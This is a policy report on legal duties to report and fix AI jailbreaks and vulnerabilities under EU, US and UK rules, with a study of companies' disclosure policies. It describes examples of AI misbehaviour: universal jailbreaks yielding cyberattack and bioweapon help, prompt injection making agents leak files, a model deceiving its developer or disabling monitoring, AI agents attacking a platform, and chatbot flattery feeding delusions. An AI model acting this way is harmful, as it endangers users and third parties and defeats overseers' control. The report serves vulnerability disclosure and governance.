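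Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Suppose a company justified releasing a model that can provide detailed information about pathogens on the grounds that its classifiers block dangerous questions about them. A universal jailbreak that defeats the classifiers would remove that justification, and the company would have to restore the protection, restrict access or find another convincing reason why the risk is acceptable. A narrow jailbreak that only produces swearing would not affect the justification.

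The weakness of this arrangement is that the company writes the criteria and is the first to judge whether it still meets them. The AI Office can check that judgement through the Model Report, in which the company explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The company must update this document when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. It must do so within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it internally. This is the closest thing to a duty to tell the authorities about a serious jailbreak that nobody has misused.

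### Serious incidents and their deadlines

When a model has contributed to actual harm, the Code requires signatories to send an initial report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, within a fixed number of days of learning that the model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the initial report |
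|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must explain the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. An authority may not learn about a jailbreak until it receives this report.

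A jailbreak that has caused no harm is at most what the Code calls a "near miss", meaning that a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses don't require their own report, but they can be grounds for updating the Model Report.

Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. This affects cases like the example at the start, in which a man wrote about his brother's delusions. If the brother ends up in hospital and the company suspects that the chatbot's flattery contributed, the 15-day deadline probably applies. If the brother has only become more certain about the television presenters, the company can argue that the harm isn't serious.

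Companies may also hesitate to report for fear of the consequences. The Code states that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this principle has not yet been proven in practice.

### Which AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold or otherwise commercially supplied in the EU. Computing done elsewhere ("remote data processing") counts as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed or commissioned the software that does it.

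In July 2026 the Commission published guidance on the Act's scope. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that under this guidance an app installed on a phone is a product, while a web application used only through a browser is not, unless it supports another product's functions. A chatbot offered only through a browser therefore falls outside the Act. But most large consumer chatbots also come as phone apps, and an app that can't answer anything without the company's hosted model seems to bring that model into scope. The Act's own example of a hosted service in scope is one that a mobile app needs to access and that the app's manufacturer developed.

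The table applies these rules to common AI products. The guidance isn't binding, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes, though regulators are expected to follow it.

| AI product | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot available only in a web browser | No, unless it supports another product |
| Chatbot app for a phone or computer | Yes, and probably the developer's hosted model behind it |
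| Coding agent installed on the user's computer | Yes, and probably the developer's hosted model behind it |
| One company's app that uses another company's hosted model | The app, yes; the model, probably not |
| Model that users download and run themselves | Probably, if the developer makes money from it |

### Whether a jailbreak is a "vulnerability"

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". EU law defines a cyber threat as any potential event or action that could harm computer systems, their users or other people. On a literal reading, a chatbot's susceptibility to a jailbreak that gets it to help with a cyberattack is a vulnerability, because someone can exploit it to harm others.

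The Act's purpose of making products secure suggests a narrower reading. The Act defines security incidents by their effect on the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or functions. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison hasn't lost data or stopped working. The reporting duty also requires that a malicious actor exploited the weakness "in a system without permission of the system owner". A user who jailbreaks a chatbot from his own account has permission to use it, but not to jailbreak it, so it is debatable whether this counts as exploitation without permission.

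The narrower reading is more convincing for jailbreaks that only produce prohibited text. But a jailbreak that makes an AI agent send its user's files to a stranger or run malicious code on the user's computer damages the security of a product someone else is using, and the Act was written for this kind of weakness. The chat history leak from the first section is an even clearer case, because it is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense if the chatbot has an app.

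### Reporting now, fixing from December 2027

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. The duty includes products that were already on the market. Reports go through a single platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). The Cyber Resilience Act sets three deadlines for an exploited vulnerability:

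- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available.

For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. If it is slow to do so, the CSIRT may tell them.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it has nothing to report, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. But it can't wait for its own staff to find evidence of an attack, because a customer's complaint or a press report can also start the reporting period, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. A researcher who sees attackers using her jailbreak should therefore tell the company, with evidence and a date. She can also notify the authorities, because the Act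 lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability in a product it covers.

The duties to receive reports and fix vulnerabilities take effect only on 11 December 2027. For the 15 months before that, the Act requires manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities but not to fix them. From December 2027, manufacturers will need a coordinated disclosure policy and procedures for handling outside reports. They must address vulnerabilities "without delay" for as long as they support the product, normally at least five years. They must also name a single point of contact that doesn't restrict users to automated tools.

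### Liability for a missing safety update

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024) lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless, though they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. Member states must apply the directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, so it covers hosted chatbots, which the Cyber Resilience Act may not.

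Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a product probably had no defect when it went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a lack of software updates needed to keep the product safe and the manufacturer could have supplied them. The developer of a hosted chatbot almost always can, because it controls the servers the system runs on. The directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates, but a company that doesn't fix a dangerous flaw may have to pay for the injuries that result.

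A claim over a jailbreak would still be difficult. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data that they don't use professionally. The claimant would have to persuade a court that a chatbot is defective because a determined person could misuse it. Some jailbreak will probably always work, so the public may not be entitled to expect a chatbot that can't be jailbroken. A claimant could more easily argue that people are entitled to expect a company to act on a serious jailbreak it has already confirmed.

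If the company is liable to the claimant, the criminal's part in the harm doesn't reduce that liability. A court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, so a judge may see the original report and the company's reply.

### One jailbreak under all three laws

Suppose a company that has signed the Code releases a new model in January 2027, as a chatbot on the web and in a phone app. In March a researcher reports a universal jailbreak that unlocks help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company confirms it on day 5. On day 20 it discovers that a criminal has used the jailbreak to get help breaking into a hospital's network, where patient records were destroyed.

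| Day | Duty to report to authorities | Duty to fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0: report arrives | None | None yet |
| 5: company confirms it | Update the Model Report within a reasonable time if the jailbreak undermines the case for release | Add safeguards or restrict the model if the risk is no longer acceptable; no fixed deadline |
| 20: company discovers misuse | The incident deadline in the Code starts, as may those in the Cyber Resilience Act | The same duty, now harder to dispute |
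| 21 | Early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act, if it applies | |
| 23 | Fuller notification under the Cyber Resilience Act, if it applies | |
| 25 | Initial incident report under the Code | |

If the model's part in the attack led to a patient's death, the Code would require the company to report the death by day 30, but the report on the cybersecurity breach would still be due by day 25. If the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the company would have to report by day 22. A developer that hadn't signed the Code would have to report "without undue delay" under Article 55, which doesn't specify a number of days.

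It is doubtful whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies. The phone app probably brings the hosted model into scope, but the jailbreak only produced advice, and the flaw that let the criminal into the hospital was presumably in the hospital's own software. The 24-hour deadline for an early warning is too short to settle a disputed definition, so a cautious company would send the warning anyway, which the Act allows it to do voluntarily.

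If the company has a working mitigation on day 30 and resolves the incident on day 40, its final report under the Cyber Resilience Act (if that Act applies) is due by day 44, and its final report under the Code is due by day 100. If the Code's safe harbour covers the researcher, the company can normally delay her publication only until about day 42, because the 30 business days run from her report, not from the confirmation.

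The hospital can't claim under the Product Liability Directive because it isn't an individual. A patient who was injured because doctors lacked her records could try to claim. Her best evidence would be what the company did in the 15 days between confirming the vulnerability and discovering the misuse. Her case would be weaker if the company had restricted the model or tightened a classifier in that time than if it had done nothing.

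### Enforcement so far

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Models that were on the market before the duties began have longer to comply, but most leading models in use today are newer. The Commission can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the maximum fine for inadequate safety measures as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal "compliance dialogues" with companies and to use its formal powers if those fail.

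The European Commission took that step within weeks. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests for information, after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The safety inquiry may have involved fewer companies, because Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets of requests. The set sent to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and training data. The other concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models, but the Commission didn't publish a list.

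Answers to the safety requests could show whether companies follow the parts of the Code that matter most to outside researchers. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, and the Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Arab 48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies by 11 October and that the requests didn't mean it had found any violation.

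There is even less to report on the other two laws. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty is a few weeks old, and its provisions on fines appear to start only in December 2027. Enforcement of the Product Liability Directive will depend on injured people going to court.

A researcher whose report goes unanswered may get help from a business that builds on the same model. According to Mondaq, such businesses have a statutory right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, including for failing to mitigate systemic risks, and a well-supported complaint can lead to a formal inquiry.

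## What American and British rules require after a report

None of the main American or British rules requires an AI company to fix a jailbreak once someone reports it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models, but these require a company to tell the state about a problem only in extreme cases, nearly all of which involve deaths, injuries or enormous damage. Their most useful provision for an outside researcher requires large companies to follow their own published safety frameworks. The Federal Trade Commission has an older power to act against companies that ignore security reports, though no court has applied it to a jailbreak. Britain relies almost entirely on voluntary codes.

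### Who has to report, and when

Only California's law is in force so far. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, the start date that the law firm Fisher Phillips had given before the governor signed it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law in full. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and later replaced most of it with a version close to California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final text. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

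All three laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That is ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
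|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened |
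| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but these penalties apply only to large ones. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue would break the law if it didn't report an incident, but the attorney general couldn't fine it under these provisions.

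A researcher whose report a company ignores cannot expect to sue under these laws either. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits. California does not expressly bar them, but it too leaves civil penalties to the attorney general.

### Why a finding that has harmed nobody triggers nothing

The duty to report depends on the term "critical safety incident", which the three laws define almost identically. It includes only these events:

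- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

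A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Risks from information the model provides don't count if people can already find that information elsewhere in much the same form.

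The first section described a researcher whose jailbreak produced prohibited help with cyberattacks in 14 of 20 attempts. Her report triggers no requirements in any of the three states. A universal jailbreak that unlocked instructions for a biological weapon wouldn't trigger any either, as long as nobody had used it to cause harm. The 24-hour deadline doesn't change this, because it applies only when a critical safety incident has already happened and poses an imminent danger.

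Deception of the developer is the only event on the list that can count without any injury or damage. An ordinary jailbreak doesn't qualify, because the user is getting around the model's safeguards and the model isn't deceiving its developer. The laws also exclude deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and they don't limit this exclusion to the company's own evaluations. So a red-teamer who provoked a model into disabling its monitoring probably wouldn't trigger a report. A report might be required if a customer noticed an AI agent doing this during ordinary work and the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

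In the earlier European example, a criminal used a jailbroken chatbot for help breaking into a hospital's network, and the EU's Code of Practice gave the company five days to report it. The American laws would probably not require a report, even if a patient died. The criminal directed the attack himself, so it wouldn't count as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and nobody stole the model or lost control of it. Fisher Phillips lists "malicious misuse" as an example of a reportable incident, which is broader than the text of the law.

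It is less clear whether a company must report an incident in which a weapon that could have killed hundreds injures five people. On a strict reading, the catastrophic risk hasn't come true, because the harm stayed below the threshold. But the definition refers to "harm resulting from" such a risk and sets no minimum for that harm, so a cautious company would report the incident.

An outside report can still affect the deadline after an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period can start when the company learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and an outsider's email with good evidence could provide those facts. California's 15-day period starts when the company "discovers" the incident, so a company could more easily argue that it discovered the incident only after an internal investigation.

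### What New York removed

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 might have covered some findings that had caused no harm. The law firm Willkie (2025) summarised the act's definition of a "safety incident" as including an incident that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A confirmed universal jailbreak for biological weapons arguably provides such evidence, though a company could have replied that a researcher's test isn't an incident. The text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, required developers to disclose each safety incident within 72 hours. It also prohibited them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have forced a company to restrict a model it couldn't protect.

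Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection is partly fair, because a developer could hardly have known in advance which jailbreaks created an unreasonable risk. The replacement is clearer, partly because it leaves out nearly everything that happens before a disaster. It also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

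New York would not need a new law to restore part of what it removed. The New York State Senate's *§ 1429. Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows the office in charge to consider additional reporting requirements if they would facilitate safety and transparency, but the office is not required to do so.

### How a company's own framework can become a duty to fix

None of the three laws requires a company to fix a particular flaw. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to publish a framework describing, among other subjects, how it approaches mitigation, and then to comply with that framework. The California and New York laws impose the same requirements. Digital Policy Alert describes the Illinois law as requiring developers to "mitigate cybersecurity risks", but the Act's text is less direct.

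California law can make a company's voluntary promise enforceable. Suppose a company's framework promises that it will reassess its safeguards within 14 days of confirming a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, and restrict the model if the safeguards no longer work. A researcher reports such a jailbreak, and the company confirms it but does nothing for two months. California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million because the company didn't follow its framework, even though nobody was hurt and the company had no incident to report.

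If the company promises only to "monitor and respond as appropriate" in its framework, the attorney general would have little to enforce. The company chooses the wording and can change it, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Penalties for breaking specific promises may encourage companies to write vaguer ones. A researcher's report should therefore quote the passage of the framework that she thinks applies.

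New York requires slightly more, because a company's framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A state bill would go further by having New York set minimum standards for frameworks, but it was still in committee in May, according to Legilist's *S 10456* (2026). Illinois will test compliance through annual independent audits starting in 2028. Auditors must have access to the unredacted material they need, and companies must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. An auditor could compare a company's files on reported jailbreaks with the commitments in its framework.

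The state laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could be liable for announcing that it had fixed a biological-weapons jailbreak if it knew that simple variants still worked. It would not be liable for leaving the flaw unfixed and saying nothing, unless its framework promised otherwise.

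### What outsiders get from the state laws

Each law requires frontier developers, when they release a new model, to publish a way for people to contact them. A general contact form appears to be enough. The laws don't require developers to set up a dedicated channel for reporting flaws, or to acknowledge or reply to reports.

In California and Illinois, a large developer must give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers internally, and must update those who report one every month on its investigation and response. An outside researcher who reported the same danger would have no right to these updates.

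Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents directly to the state. The authorities must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public, in the wording of the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026). Individual incident reports are exempt from public records laws, so a researcher may never learn whether a company reported the incident she warned about. The states will publish anonymised summaries instead, with California's first due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

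Federal rules could eventually replace the state reporting process. All three laws let a developer follow a federal standard for incident reports instead if the state finds it at least substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits.

### The Federal Trade Commission and ignored reports

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair practices in most industries, including AI. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

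The FTC applied this test to vulnerability reports in its 2013 complaint against HTC America. HTC had modified the software on its phones in ways that could let malicious apps send text messages or record audio without the owner's permission. The complaint listed several failures, including inadequate security training and testing. The FTC also faulted HTC for having no process for receiving and addressing vulnerability reports from researchers and the public, which delayed its chance to correct the flaws. The settlement required HTC to develop and release patches, set up a security programme and undergo independent assessments for 20 years.

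In 2014 the FTC charged Fandango, which sold cinema tickets through an app, with deception because it had told customers that their information was secure. A researcher had warned the company about a security flaw through its customer service form, but an automated system mistook the warning for a password reset request, sent him instructions and marked the matter as resolved. Because the charge was deception, the case supports the unfairness argument only indirectly.

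The 2016 case against ASUS, which makes internet routers, did include a charge of unfairness. The FTC accused ASUS of handling researchers' reports inadequately and of failing to look for other instances of the flaws they described. Attackers eventually gained access to storage devices belonging to more than 12,900 customers.

### Whether that reasoning reaches jailbreaks

The FTC's reasoning applies most easily to flaws that hurt a product's own users. A chatbot that leaks conversations is close to the earlier cases, and so is an AI agent that a stranger can manipulate into sending out its user's files. If several people had reported such a flaw to an inbox that nobody read, the FTC would have a case much like those it has brought before.

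A case over jailbreaks that produce dangerous advice is harder to make, because the user wanted the advice and the victims are other people, but it could still succeed. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled against a company whose website let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to take money from people who had never visited the site, and the court held that the company's own conduct had contributed to the injury.

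The need to show injury is a bigger obstacle. In 2017 a federal judge dismissed an unfairness claim against D-Link, another router maker, because the FTC had described insecure products without alleging that anyone had lost money or had personal data exposed. The FTC Act also covers practices likely to cause injury, so another judge could decide differently. But a jailbreak that nobody has misused would make a weak first case.

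The FTC would also have to weigh the drawbacks of a fix, including the harmless requests that a stricter model would refuse. The agency asks for reasonable security, so it is unlikely to demand a model that nobody can jailbreak. It could make a stronger case against how a company handled the report, for example if staff never tried to reproduce the jailbreak, or blocked the exact prompt without testing variants.

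The FTC could therefore plausibly treat ignoring jailbreak reports as an unfair practice if serious harm followed. But HTC and ASUS both settled before a court had tested the argument, which weakens the precedent. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice of this kind. It usually obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency had opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether the inquiry covers how companies handle outside reports, and an investigation doesn't mean that any company broke the law.

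### The federal vulnerability clearinghouse

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, could have created a place to send findings that affect several companies. Section 2(d) requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Participation is voluntary for the AI industry and for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems.

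According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, find and validate them, and coordinate and prioritise fixes and the distribution of patches. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that participants may use AI tools to find flaws in critical infrastructure. As described, the clearinghouse deals mainly with flaws that AI helps find in other software, and it isn't clear whether it covers jailbreaks.

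Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) describes the clearinghouse more broadly, as a place for AI companies and government agencies to exchange information about potential vulnerabilities. These could include weaknesses in the models themselves. But the order doesn't require AI companies to submit the reports they receive, and the description mentions no role for individual researchers.

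Little is known about what the agencies have built. In June, the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) was still waiting for details of the clearinghouse's structure and how organisations could take part. It expected more clarity over the summer, because most of the order's directives had deadlines of 30 to 60 days. Those deadlines have now passed, but a researcher shouldn't rely on the clearinghouse until she has confirmed that it is operating and accepts reports from individuals.

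*New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the order's federal review of new models is also voluntary. But the government has stronger powers. That same month, it used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak.

### What British codes and guidance ask for

Britain has no equivalent of the American state laws. Its most relevant document is the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in January 2025. The Code is voluntary, and no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it. Its main provisions use the word "shall" to mark what a company must do to follow the Code.

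Under the Code, developers and the organisations that run AI systems should publish a process for disclosing vulnerabilities, and prepare and test a plan for security incidents. Developers should supply security updates where possible and tell users about them. If they can't supply an update, they should have a way to raise the problem with customers and other developers. The Code therefore allows for flaws that may have no patch, which fits AI models better than an unconditional duty to fix would. It sets no deadline for a reply or a fix.

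The Code covers cyber security, however. An attack that makes an AI system reveal confidential data is clearly a cyber security problem, but a jailbreak that only produces prohibited advice may not be. A company could therefore follow much of the Code while sending reports of such jailbreaks elsewhere or rejecting them.

In 2025 ETSI, a European standards body, published TS 104 223, a technical specification based on the Code, and later developed it into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard helps customers in any country ask for the same measures. It doesn't bind a company by itself, but a hospital or government department that buys an AI system can write it into the contract. The buyer could then enforce the disclosure and update provisions, though the researcher who found the flaw could not.

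Official advice on jailbreaks is more specific but also voluntary, so researchers can't demand that companies follow it. In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute discuss how to adapt vulnerability disclosure to weaknesses in AI safeguards. They recommend a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as a finding, and reports that staff can track and reproduce. They also advise companies to find and fix the easy weaknesses themselves before inviting outsiders, since sorting reports takes considerable work. A company that followed this advice would avoid many of the problems described in the earlier sections.

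### The British rules that do bind companies

Binding duties come from laws that Parliament wrote without jailbreaks in mind. Under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, makers of internet-connected consumer devices must publish a contact for security reports. Since April 2024 they have also had to state when a reporter will receive an acknowledgement and further updates until the issue is resolved. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

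That is a better promise of communication than outsiders get from any of the American laws, but its scope is narrow. It would apply to a smart speaker or a talking toy with a built-in chatbot, at least for security issues in the device and its software, but not to a chatbot on a website. The maker must say how long it will provide security updates, but the Act doesn't set a deadline for fixing a reported flaw.

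UK data protection law also applies to hosted chatbots. The customer in the first section who found another person's conversations in her chat history had discovered a leak of personal data. The company responsible would have to keep such data appropriately secure, which in practice means closing the leak. It would also have to notify the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. This law would offer no comparable help to the man whose brother received flattering answers about coded television messages, because nobody's data had leaked.

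The table compares the duties each rule creates. The state-law duties apply to frontier developers, but only large developers must have a framework.

| Rule | Have a channel | Report to authorities | Follow its own published framework | Fix a reported flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, a general means of contact | Critical safety incidents only | Yes | Only if the framework promises it |
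| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, a general means of contact | Critical safety incidents only | Yes | Only if the framework promises it |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Yes, a general means of contact | Critical safety incidents only | Yes, from January 2028 | Only if the framework promises it |
| FTC Act | No explicit duty, but lacking one can support an unfairness case | No | No explicit duty, but misleading promises can be deceptive | No general duty, but a settlement or order can require it |
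| US clearinghouse, June 2026 order | No | Voluntary | No | No |
| UK AI cyber security code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | No | No | Voluntary, with updates where possible |
| UK guidance on safeguard weaknesses | Voluntary | No | No | No |
| UK product security law | Yes, for connected consumer devices | No duty to report each flaw | No | No |
| UK data protection law | No dedicated channel for flaws | Personal data breaches, normally within 72 hours | No | Yes, where needed to keep personal data appropriately secure |

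## Where to report, and what companies refuse to accept

Almost none of these laws requires a company to accept a report about a jailbreak, so researchers depend on each company's own disclosure policy. Most AI companies' policies don't mention jailbreaks, and most of the policies that mention them exclude them. But an exclusion often means only that the company won't pay for the report, and some of these policies give another address for reporting jailbreaks.

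### What 264 companies accept

The broadest evidence comes from *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, in which Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh analysed the policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. They excluded firms that had only added a chatbot to their website. The sample covers mainstream products well but may not represent small firms.

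To find each company's policy, the team searched the large bug bounty platforms, the web and the company's security.txt file, a file on its website that lists the contact for security reports. They then checked the company's own site. They found policies for 168 companies and no reporting channel for the other 96, or 36%. They may have missed a few channels, but a researcher trying to report a vulnerability would probably miss those too.

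Only 48 companies, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The team split the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by topic, such as a type of flaw the company accepts or a reason it gives for an exclusion. Two members first labelled the same 100 passages independently to test the method. Their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so one of them labelled the rest alone.

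Piao, Li and Woods sorted all 264 companies into three groups.

| Group | Companies | What someone with an AI finding can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 encourage AI reports and explain what they accept; 29 only list AI products or flaws in their ordinary policy; 8 offer no reward for AI flaws but name another route |
| Silent | 115 | A policy or contact for security reports, with no mention of AI |
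| Restrictive | 103 | 96 have no channel; 7 explicitly refuse AI reports |

These names can mislead someone with a jailbreak. Google and Meta are among the nine companies that encourage AI reports, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave list both among those that exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI counts as proactive because it names another route. Nearly all the "restrictive" companies simply have no channel, and one of the seven that refuse AI reports, the Brazilian bank Nubank, calls its refusal temporary. Silence isn't a refusal either. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy but has fixed one that let attackers run code through its agent. (The groups also don't quite match the count of 48 companies that mention AI, since 46 and 7 make 53.)

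The next table shows how many policies include or exclude some common types of flaw. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page, so that the system follows them.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the attacker shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the attacker has no permission for | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
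| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The study's headline figure, that 27% of policies accept jailbreaks, comes from three policies out of eleven. If one of the eight companies that exclude jailbreaks started accepting them, the figure would rise to 36%. Piao, Li and Woods also give two different acceptance rates for hallucinations, 14% and 17%, and a single policy would account for the difference. It is safer to conclude that at least 253 of the 264 companies didn't mention jailbreaking, and that most of those that did wouldn't accept it as a valid finding.

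Companies are much more willing to accept a flaw when its description names the damage, and the technique matters less. Policies mentioned flaws in terms of a broken security goal, such as exposed data or unauthorised actions, 32 times and accepted them 29 times. The July 2024 version of OpenAI's bounty page on the platform Bugcrowd excluded anything about the content of a model's answers unless it had a "directly verifiable security impact". Someone whose jailbreak makes an AI agent reveal another customer's files should therefore report exposed files and mention the jailbreak as the method.

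Policies that mention AI also offer reporters better terms. Of these 48 policies, 65% include a commitment on response times and 67% include some form of safe harbour, compared with 31% and 18% of the 120 policies that don't mention AI. In total, roughly 54 companies, or one in five of the whole sample, offer any safe harbour. The difference between the two groups probably reflects experience more than any special concern for AI, because companies with mature security programmes tend to write longer, more comprehensive policies. Some of the commitments are vague, such as a promise to reply "as soon as possible".

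The team then compared the policies with 320 incidents involving the sampled companies from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such content. The database relies on press coverage and public submissions, so it probably overrepresents visible harms relative to less visible security breaches. Even allowing for this, the gap is wide. The man whose brother believed that television presenters were sending him messages, for example, would struggle to find a bounty that accepted his complaint.

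These results describe policies up to August 2025, and companies revise them often. The earliest mention of AI that the team found was from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. The team counted 205 AI-related changes up to August 2025, most of them since 2023.

### The reasons for excluding jailbreaks

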